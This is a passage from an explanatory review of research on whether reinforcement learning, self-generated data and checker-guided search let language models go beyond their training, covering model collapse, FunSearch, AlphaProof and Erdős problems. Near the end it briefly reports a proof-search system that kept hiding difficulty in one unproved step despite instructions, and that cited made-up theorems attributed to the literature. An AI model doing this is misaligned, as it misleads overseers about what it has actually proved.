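Lee and colleagues tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter model and five sets of mathematics problems. With eight rollouts per problem, the hinted model's average single-attempt accuracy was 48.9%. GRPO scored 45.4% with eight rollouts, 47.0% with 16 and 48.7% with 32, but only 45.1% with 64. The hinted model matched GRPO's best result while generating about a fifth as many tokens. GRPO's decline at 64 rollouts shows that generating more samples doesn't reliably improve training, even though it makes a rare success more likely.

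Hints chosen at random from the list worked better than those ranked most suitable. Lee and colleagues conclude that hints help mainly by making the rollouts differ. But the hints are names of techniques that mathematicians already use, so they can help a model find an unusual application of a known method but can't include a method that nobody has invented.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, go further and use help that is often wrong. For 20% of training prompts, a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters writes the first few steps, and the 7-billion-parameter model being trained finishes the solution. Another language model graded samples of these openings and rated most as misleading or offering no real guidance. Openings from models in the trained model's own family were more accurate but helped less. The benefit therefore seems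 to come from putting the model in unfamiliar positions rather than from the smaller model's guidance.

This recovered about two-thirds of the coverage that GRPO had lost, but coverage remained below the base model's. When half the prompts had such openings instead of a fifth, the gain within 128 attempts almost disappeared.

Cai and colleagues first draw 256 samples per training problem to find out which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never. A teacher model then writes structured solutions to just 20 of these problems, half rarely solved and half just out of reach. After briefly fine-tuning the model on these solutions, they train it with GRPO on a mix of hard problems and enough solvable ones to provide some reward. They repeat the cycle three times.

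| Source of help | Attempts per problem | Base model | Plain GRPO | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model itself (Zhou) | 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |
| Openings from a weaker model (Shen and colleagues) | 128 | 72.2% | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| Solutions from a teacher (Cai and colleagues) | 256 | 49.0% | 48.5% | 58.8% |

The rows use different problems and models, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Cai's figures are averages over five models and three benchmarks, and the gain of 9.8 points over the base models is by far the largest. Of 538 cases in which a base model failed every attempt at a problem, the trained version solved 226. The trained versions also failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded. This looks like clear evidence of expansion.

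Some of it is probably an artefact of the test, however. One of the five base models was a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had already trained on its own reasoning, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on one attempt and only 15% of MATH500. Scores that low suggest the test was cutting off the model's answers or failing to recognise them, so part of what the model learned in training may have been to finish its answers in the required form. For another model, the published scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but Cai and colleagues count 86.

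The more believable part of the gain came from a teacher that could already solve the problems, not from the model's own exploration. This makes the method useful for bringing a small model closer to a large one. It is much less useful for the strongest models, which have no better teacher, or for problems that nobody has solved.

### When correct answers don't help

All these calculations assume that once training samples a correct solution, the model can learn from it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that this assumption often fails. They trained three small models with GRPO and examined the hard problems, those with an initial success rate below 10%. They called a problem unlearnable if training sampled at least one correct rollout but the final success rate was still below 10%. To reduce the effect of luck, they counted only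 problems that were classified the same way in three separate training runs.

| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The remaining problems gave mixed results. For two of the three models, more hard problems were unlearnable than learned.

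The rarity of correct rollouts doesn't seem to explain why some problems were unlearnable. On the two smaller set-ups, the team made sure that every group of eight contained exactly one correct rollout, reusing old ones where necessary. Performance still improved on the learnable problems, though more slowly, but not on the unlearnable ones. Training the smallest model only on unlearnable problems, with groups of 64, made no meaningful difference, and neither did fine-tuning it on correct answers from a model 14 times its size. The correct rollouts weren't unusually improbable for the model. It also didn't help to loosen the limit on how far each update could move the model or to remove the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

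Many of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. One problem asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least zero. The left side equals twice the larger of x + y and z, so both must be at most 4. The region is therefore a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, and its volume is 32. The model instead described a square of area 256, multiplied it by one-eighth without justification, and also got 32. GRPO rewarded every token of this answer, although the answer contains no method that would work on another problem.

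Another language model graded the reasoning behind correct answers. It gave lower scores for unlearnable problems than for learnable ones, and the gap widened during training. If most of a problem's correct answers are lucky, compute estimates should use the probability of a sound solution, which may be far lower than the measured success rate.

Chen and colleagues also compared the weight updates computed from correct rollouts on different problems. On easy problems, the updates pointed in similar directions, so learning one problem helped with others. On unlearnable problems, the updates had little in common with those for any other problem, including new problems that GPT-5 had written to require the same strategy. The team concludes that the model represents these problems badly and that reinforcement learning can't easily fix this.

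Breaking the problems into parts didn't solve this either. GPT-5 split each unlearnable problem into subproblems whose answers readily give the full answer. The model being trained learned the subproblems well but barely improved on the original problems. Learning steps one at a time therefore makes a rare solution easier to find only if the model can also combine the steps, and Yuan and colleagues' experiments suggest that combining them takes separate practice.

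"Unlearnable" is too strong for some of these cases. A problem whose success rate rose from 0.1% to 9% during training would still count as unlearnable, although the chance of solving it within 256 attempts would have gone from 23% to nearly 100%. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might find sound solutions where a model with half a billion parameters can only guess. More training on text before reinforcement learning may also help. In versions of Llama trained on another 20 billion tokens, hard problems required changes to the model more like those for other problems, though the team didn't test whether this made the unlearnable ones learnable.

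## Whether a model can learn from data it generates

Most of the training methods covered so far train a model on text it wrote itself, which is one kind of synthetic data, or training examples produced by a program. One objection is that a model shouldn't learn anything from text it can already write. A theorem of information theory makes this objection precise. The objection holds for text that nothing outside the model has checked, but the theorem leaves two ways around it.

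### The information argument

The data processing inequality states that no amount of processing can increase the information that data contain about their source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to models that train on their own output. Let X stand for whatever makes answers right or wrong, and Zₜ for the model after round t. If the model writes some text and the next model learns only from that text, then

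I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another.

Suppose a compound's melting point appears nowhere in the training text, and a model considers eight values equally likely. If the model wrote a million sentences stating the melting point, each value would appear in about an eighth of them, and a model trained on those sentences would be no closer to the truth. Picking out the right value takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which have to come from a measurement or from a prompt that quotes one. Random sampling makes the sentences more varied, but it adds no information about the compound.

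A verifier changes the calculation. If S is an outside signal, such as the results of running a program, the limit becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The extra term is what S reveals about X beyond what the model already contains. This is an upper limit, so it allows improvement without guaranteeing it.

The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that inferred a user's requirements and decided whether a reply met them. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts without changing the replies. It accepted fewer replies each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although each criticism looked reasonable by itself.

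### How much a verdict is worth

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability P as log(1/P), which is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If one output in 1,000 is correct and a perfect verifier accepts an output, the verdict conveys log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information about which outputs are correct. Ten yes-or-no questions are likewise enough to pick one item from a list of 1,000.

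If one output in a thousand is correct, confirming a correct output conveys about 10 bits, while a rejection conveys only 0.0014 bits because the output was almost certain to be wrong. A thousand checks therefore yield about 11.4 bits on average, or 0.011 bits each. The average is highest, at one bit per check, when half of the outputs are correct.

A verifier's mistakes matter most when correct outputs are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output but also 1% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about 9% of the accepted outputs would be correct, and each acceptance would give 6.5 bits of information about whether the output is correct, instead of the 10 bits from a perfect verifier. If the model succeeded half the time, 99% of the outputs accepted by the same verifier would be correct.

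### What computation adds

A proof's validity follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, which a language model's training text almost certainly includes. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out every proof checker's verdict in advance, so strictly speaking, a verdict isn't new information in the way a measurement is. But, as Turing noted, someone who knows a fact doesn't automatically know its consequences.

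Finzi and colleagues argue that standard information theory doesn't account for this because it assumes unlimited computation. Their main example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess. A short program can contain the rules of chess and the training method, and it needs no human games. By the usual measures, the trained network contains hardly any information beyond that program, yet it takes up megabytes and plays better than any person. The number 8,633 likewise determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them still takes computation.

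Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A test of the measure used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Language models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. With one rule, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With another, the results looked random and the models made no progress. With a third, they kept improving as training continued. All three rules were about equally simple and required the same amount of computation, but only the third produced data with a lot to learn.

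This suggests that a model can make useful training data without any new facts by computing in the easy direction and training in the hard one. For example, differentiating x² sin x gives 2x sin x + x² cos x. The model can then train on integrating that result, with x² sin x as the known answer. Finzi and colleagues similarly recommend generating data with functions that are hard to reverse.

Learning can still take too much computation to be practical. In another test, the researchers hid some of the cells in the starting row, so the model had to work out what they could have been. The compute needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model were checking every combination. Ten hidden cells have 1,024 combinations, and 40 have about a trillion.

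### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that models that keep training on unfiltered model output gradually lose the rare parts of the original data and then start to produce errors of their own. They call this model collapse.

The simplest version requires no flaw in the model. Suppose each model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly and generates 1,000 examples to train the next.

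1. An expression that makes up 0.1% of the original data should appear once in the 1,000 examples, but 37% of the time it won't appear at all.
2. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero. Later models never see it either, so it can't return.
3. If it does appear, its frequency may go up or down by chance, and the next generation brings the same risk again.

| Share of the original data | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 10 |
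|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1% | Less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

Common expressions last longer, but over enough generations all except one will disappear. Each expression's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original data. Real models also introduce error because the network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of the training passages, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

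The models in the experiment wrote with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuations, so rare text probably vanished faster than it would have with ordinary sampling. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the decline levelled off in an earlier version of the study, with perplexity 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

When a model trains on its own output, losing rare outputs matters more for discovery than producing nonsense, because a verifier can't select a solution that the model no longer generates.

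### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't discard existing data after training a model. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories, and each model wrote a new set as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of text. When the team added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the models did as well as the first or better. The size of the training set didn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit came from keeping a fixed original set and didn't depend on human authorship.

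The team also worked out a simple case exactly. A linear model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates new data, with new noise, for the next model. If the first model has an error of e, the nth has an average error of

n × e if each data set replaces the last,

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e if the data accumulate.

When data accumulate, the ith data set makes up only 1/i of the total when it is added, so its noise shifts the fit 1/i as much as it would alone and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if each new data set replaces the last, and 1.55 times if the data accumulate.

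In this case the sum also never falls below 1, so keeping the original data prevents later models from collapsing but doesn't make them better than the first. It also doesn't fully preserve rare features. In a test on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

Later work has mostly clarified when collapse occurs. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of it in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. Two teams looked at the same graph, in which the error doubled and then stopped rising, and only one called it collapse. Schaeffer's group thinks a catastrophic decline is unlikely because developers keep their old data and improve its quality, but it expects models to lose some rare material and doesn't know how much. Schaeffer and Kazdan aren't neutral, since both had worked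 on the research that found accumulation safe, but their prediction that models will lose rare material goes against their own position.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another, and shows that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model learns only from stable sources.

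### Outplaying the players in the training data

A model can sometimes do better than everyone it learned from, even without a verifier. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online chess games. Each model's training data included only games between players below a certain rating, with no ratings or evaluations of the moves. The team rated the models by having each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

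| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 (about 1450 in another passage of the paper) |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than the players |

Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The improvement appeared only at low temperatures.

Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a position and the rest make six different mistakes, 10% each. A model that has learned these frequencies and samples at temperature 1 will also find the right move 40% of the time. Near temperature zero, it will always play the most common move, which is the right one. If a game has five such positions, a typical player gets all five right about 1% of the time, while the model near temperature zero always does. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the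 players.

The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake in a position, the model will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model didn't improve, since the stronger players' moves were less varied. They also found that low temperature helped a lot in a few positions and little in most, as one would expect if it mainly prevents occasional blunders.

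This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the information about good moves was already in the games, spread across many players. The model could play a whole game that no weak player would have managed, but it built that game from moves such players commonly make. Choosing the most likely move also disfavors rare ideas. For example, a majority vote among human Go players would have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. The researchers say their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of human experts.

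A model could improve a little by training on its own low-temperature games, since these contain fewer blunders than the games it was first trained on. Repeating the process would probably add little, because the first round would have removed most of the disagreement that makes the vote useful.

### Filtered and unfiltered data for reasoning

If the information argument is right, checking synthetic data should make it more useful. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data clearly worked better than training on unchecked data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written set. But the measured benefits for reasoning are often small.

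*SynthRL* (2025) tested machine-written questions for a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about pictures. The standard method checks each question by having the same model try it several times.

| How the system checked new questions | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Several attempts by the model being trained | 57.2% |
| One attempt by the same model | 56.5% |
| No check | 55.8% |
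| A different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did the checking | 55.7% |

Checking added 1.4 percentage points, but the whole gain disappeared when a different model did the checking. The paper's explanation is that repeated attempts by the model being trained show whether a question is at the right difficulty. The result is therefore only weak evidence that removing faulty questions helps.

Evidence from programming is more relevant to the question because the checks apply to solutions. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), models trained on correct synthetic solutions scored 3 points higher on single attempts than models trained on incorrect ones. But requiring every solution to pass all its tests discarded useful ones, and relaxing that rule or adding a language model's judgement raised scores by 2 to 4 points. The paper also cites a comparison in which filtering with tests written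 by a language model didn't improve results. Such tests can be wrong, and they may reject correct solutions that they weren't written to handle.

*S³-R1* (2026) trains a model to look up information and reason about it. Leaving out the check on synthetic questions also lowered the model's single-attempt accuracy. Training on checked synthetic questions without the original ones produced no progress.

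Some developers have the model check its own work. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model's solution enters the training set only if it passes three tests, each repeated several times. The model tries to reconstruct the question from the answer, looks for errors, and judges whether the solution is complete. By the information argument, self-checking can't add facts the model lacks. It can still help through computation, because finding a mistake in a finished solution is often easier than avoiding it. However, a false belief that leads to a wrong solution can also lead the model to approve it.

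The results from *SynthRL*, *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* and *S³-R1* are all average accuracies, so they don't show whether training on checked data brings new problems within practical reach. Filtering for correctness may not be enough to do so because, like rewarding correctness, it doesn't favour rare correct solutions over common ones. If an original method accounts for one in 1,000 correct solutions and a developer keeps four correct solutions per problem at random, the stored set will omit the method 99.6% of the time. Repeated training on such sets could therefore make a model lose rare methods, as in model collapse, even if every stored solution is correct. Keeping one example of each distinct method would prevent this, but it would require a program that can tell a difference in method from a difference in wording.

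## Whether search with a checker goes beyond the model

A language model can also build on its best outputs without any training. A separate program scores each output and puts the good ones in the model's next prompt, so progress accumulates outside the model. Researchers have found new mathematics this way since 2023, but they chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs, which makes it harder to tell how much the model contributed.

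### Proposing, scoring and reusing programs

FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, searches for a program that generates a solution instead of searching for the solution directly. As Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues explain in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the user supplies a scoring program and a skeleton with one function left to fill in. FunSearch then repeats this cycle:

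1. It picks two stored versions of the function, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the first line of version 2.
3. The language model writes the rest of version 2.
4. The scoring program runs the new version. If it works, FunSearch stores it with its score.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. From time to time it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. This makes it less likely that one early high-scoring program dominates the whole search.

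AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses the same kind of loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's two parts as a generator, a language model that alters good programs, and an evaluator, which scores the results. FunSearch changes one function, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite many parts of a program. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that in one case the changes took 15 successive mutations.

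A search that keeps each useful change as soon as it appears replaces one very unlikely success with a series of likelier ones, as partial credit does during training, but the model doesn't have to learn anything. Suppose the model proposes each of 15 useful changes once in 20 attempts, provided the earlier ones are in place. The search then needs about 300 attempts on average, while writing the finished program in one go would take 20¹⁵, or about 33 quintillion.

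The search finds a prompt that makes the model likely to write a good program, and nobody could have written that prompt in advance. The search doesn't change what the model can write in principle.

The saving depends on each change raising the score by itself. If two of the changes help only together, the search has to find both at once, which takes about 400 attempts in this example. If none of the 15 helps without all the others, search is no better than writing the program in one go.

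### A larger cap set

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are built from lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if their digits in every position are all the same or all different, as with 00, 11 and 22. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for each n. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, and the largest cap set anyone had built before FunSearch contained 496 of them.

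The skeleton gave every list a priority, went through the lists from highest to lowest, and added each one that didn't complete a line. The language model wrote only the priority function, which started by giving every list a priority of zero. FunSearch found a function that produces a cap set of 512 lists. The priority this function gives a list depends partly on whether the list has the same digit in mirrored positions, and the researchers used that clue to work out an explicit recipe for the set. The previous record had come from combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way, and nobody had given FunSearch that method. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

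People contributed more to a related result, about how fast the largest cap set grows with n. Its size grows roughly like Cⁿ, and the best proven lower bound on C was 2.2180. FunSearch raised it to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the code it had written and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the improvement came after people had read the program. The best upper bound was still much higher, at 2.756.

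### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The standard way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 arrangement of smaller matrices and applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Its language models improved an optimisation program, and that program, rather than the models, found the 48 products.

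A month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) published a version that also takes 48 multiplications but doesn't need complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* later reduced the rounding errors. Whether 47 multiplications are possible remains open. Epoch AI poses this as a challenge in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, but warns that someone might meet it with more computing power alone, without learning any mathematics from it.

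### Training while working on one problem

Proofs don't suit FunSearch, because a proof checker normally gives no partial score to a proof that is almost right. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean one step at a time. After each step, called a tactic, Lean lists the goals that remain. A neural network generates candidates for the next tactic, and a tree search explores different sequences of tactics, much as AlphaGo's search explores moves. When the search finds a complete proof, reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to generate similar tactics.

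For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates variants, such as special cases, and trains on them before returning to the original problem. Easier variants can provide rewards when the original problem almost never does, and the techniques learned on them may carry over. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits AlphaProof with silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where a separate program handled the geometry.

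In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a single open problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs for 50 steps. In each step, the open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 solutions, many of them starting from earlier ones, and training then updates its weights. A run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

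log E[ exp(βR) ],

where R is a solution's score and β sets how strongly training favours the best. At β = 20, a solution that scores 1.1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that scores 1.0. The rule for choosing which earlier solution to build on resembles AlphaGo's, but it judges a starting point by the best result it has led to, whereas AlphaGo used the average.

One test problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. A better construction lowers the upper bound on a constant. Another task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor.

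| Method | Model | Erdős bound (lower is better) | Running time on an H100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | None | 0.380927 | 1,371 μs |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 | 0.380924 | Not tested |
| 25,600 separate samples | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 5,390 μs |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1,161 μs |

The value of search varies a great deal between problems. On the Erdős problem, sampling from a newer model without search beat AlphaEvolve's search with older models, but on the graphics task, the same number of separate samples produced a program almost five times slower than TTT-Discover's. TTT-Discover's gain on the Erdős problem was modest. It closed less than 3% of the gap between the best human result and the best lower bound on the constant, which is 0.379005.

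The comparison with separate samples doesn't isolate the effect of training, because TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions. The team also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that reuses solutions without training. OpenEvolve reached only 0.380965, but its prompts grew so long that they left too little room for many of its outputs. On another inequality, TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's record.

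### Nine of 353 Erdős problems

In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Erdős and his collaborators left more than a thousand open problems, and volunteers had written 353 of them in Lean. The team's most elaborate system solved nine of the 353, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the other 344. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

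The elaborate system runs several copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They write proof sketches, which are Lean proofs with gaps, and share them through a database. Each copy can use AlphaProof to fill a gap. A cheaper model compares sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system uses these comparisons to choose which sketches to develop further.

Problem 125 shows how Gemini and AlphaProof work together. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, which roughly means that their share of the numbers up to N stays above some fixed level above zero as N grows. The proof that they don't relies on powers of 3 that nearly equal powers of 4, such as 243 and 256. In an example run, AlphaProof proved every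 step of the proof sketch except the central one. Gemini flagged that step as too big and split it into simpler ones, which AlphaProof then proved.

The team later tried simpler systems on the nine solved problems. In the most basic one, Gemini wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages, revised the proof, and wrote notes for the next round. This system had no shared database, ranking or AlphaProof, but it solved all nine problems with 100 attempts at each. The elaborate system cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic one on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the rest. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic system with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

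These results suggest that the model matters more than the design of the search. Organising 100 attempts well won't help if the model almost never finds the key idea. However, the comparison is biased because it used only problems that the elaborate system had already solved, which leaves out any that only the basic system can solve.

Later tests support the same conclusion. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to newer general-purpose models with little more than a command line, a text editor and Lean. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, compared with 44 for the elaborate system, at a similar cost per success. Tsoukalas and colleagues had checked by hand that the Lean statements of their 44 matched the intended conjectures. Adamczewski didn't do this, so some of the 147 may have been resolved only because their Lean statements were flawed, but more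 than 100 would have to be flawed to erase the lead. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more complex agent raised the success rate on a 100-conjecture sample.

The newer models make that comparison uneven. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and gave a simple loop better tools for working with Lean. On five of the Erdős problems, the loop's single attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the elaborate system. But all 16 of the simple loop's attempts at problem 125 failed, so the more elaborate search still seems to help on at least some of the hardest problems.

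A bigger search budget also helps, but with diminishing returns. Adamczewski found that success rises by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. The best model resolved 44% of the 100-conjecture sample at up to $200 per conjecture. If the trend continued, reaching 64% would take about $20,000 per conjecture.

### Whether the checker does the discovering

A sceptic could argue that the model only supplies random variation, and that the discoveries are mainly due to the checker and the people who set up the problem. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* tests this by removing parts of FunSearch. The task was to build a set of 3,003 lists used in the work on cap-set growth.

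| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: every prompt is the original one | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few for these counts to prove much. If two successes fell at random among ten runs, both would land in a given group of five 22% of the time. The sizes of the sets are better evidence, and by that measure removing evolution or the skeleton hurt results most among the changes that kept the language model. Without evolution, the checker still scored every program, but the scores never influenced what the model wrote next. Using a checker only to pick the best of many separate samples was therefore not enough.

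Random edits also did badly, with every run still at least 240 lists short after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had even tuned the edits so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, an advantage the language model didn't have. Still, random edits did better than the researchers had expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the selection of good programs contributed a lot to the search.

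Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model in FunSearch used little knowledge of the problem and mainly supplied varied, working code with an occasional interesting idea. That seems right, but the sceptic's objection is much weaker for the Lean proofs, because smaller models with the same checker, problem statements and loop solved nothing.

Feedback also matters in Lean. Moalla and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash 100 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. It solved 69 with tools for looking up theorems and testing fragments of a proof, and 49 without them. It solved 18 in a different loop that made it rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. The model's knowledge was the same in all three cases, so a score from one loop can be far below what a model can do.

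Some problem statements reveal more of the answer than others. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that guided it to valid solutions. Rewriting a question for Lean can also narrow it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) includes the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Lean needs a statement to prove or disprove, so the benchmark replaces the question with three statements, one for each answer mathematicians haven't ruled out (5, 6 and 7).

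But a precise statement usually contains no hint of its proof. Problem 125, for example, had been available to mathematicians for decades. A system can also find part of the statement. In an optimisation problem, Tsoukalas and colleagues left an algorithm's step sizes blank, and their system found new step sizes and proved that the algorithm converges faster with them than previously shown.

### Problems without a cheap checker

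FunSearch works best when a computer can score solutions quickly, the score shows small improvements, and the user can isolate one part of a program to improve. TTT-Discover, too, was tested only on problems with graded scores. Adamczewski points out that the vast majority of open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, not an object that a computer can measure.

Since Lean can't score an unfinished proof, Tsoukalas and colleagues relied on a language model's rankings, with mixed results. In many of the top-ranked sketches for unsolved problems, a single unproved step restated the original problem in slightly different words. Others relied on made-up theorems that the model attributed to the literature. The system kept leaving the difficulty in one unproved step even when told not to.

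Lean also needs definitions for everything a problem mentions. The successes are mostly in areas where its library is well developed, such as combinatorics and number theory. The team says problems requiring extensive new theory are further out of reach than the Erdős problems it failed to solve. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a new definition, but it can't establish whether the definition is worth having.

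A checker also enforces only the conditions someone wrote down. Moalla and colleagues' system "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem proved two decades ago, because the Lean version left out a condition. In the graphics task, expert reviewers warned that TTT-Discover's winning program used low-precision arithmetic. The contest allowed such arithmetic, but it could make larger calculations unstable.

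Outside mathematics and computing, the main obstacle is often the time each check takes. FunSearch needed about two million programs to find the set of 3,003 lists, and a few computers could score all the programs in two days. If each check were a day-long laboratory experiment, running two million one after another would take about 5,500 years.

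## Whether recent mathematical results are discoveries

Most claims that a language model has discovered something concern mathematics, because mathematicians and proof checkers can settle whether a proof is correct. A correct proof isn't always a discovery, since someone may have published it already or the person asking may have supplied the main idea. Even a real discovery doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning made it possible, because the base model might also have found it with enough attempts. The best-documented case is a result from May 2026 about distances between points.

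### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. As OpenAI (2026) explains, n points on a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives more pairs. For example, the steps (1, 8) and (4, 7) both have a squared length of 65, and swapping the coordinates or changing their signs gives 16 steps of that length. In a grid with spacing 1/√65, each point away from the edge therefore has 16 neighbours at distance 1, which makes eight pairs per point instead of two.

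Bigger grids allow even more steps of equal length, and Erdős showed that the number of pairs can reach

n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. Since C/log log n shrinks towards zero, this grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, or more exactly that any extra exponent must tend to zero as n grows. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is much higher, at roughly n^(4/3).

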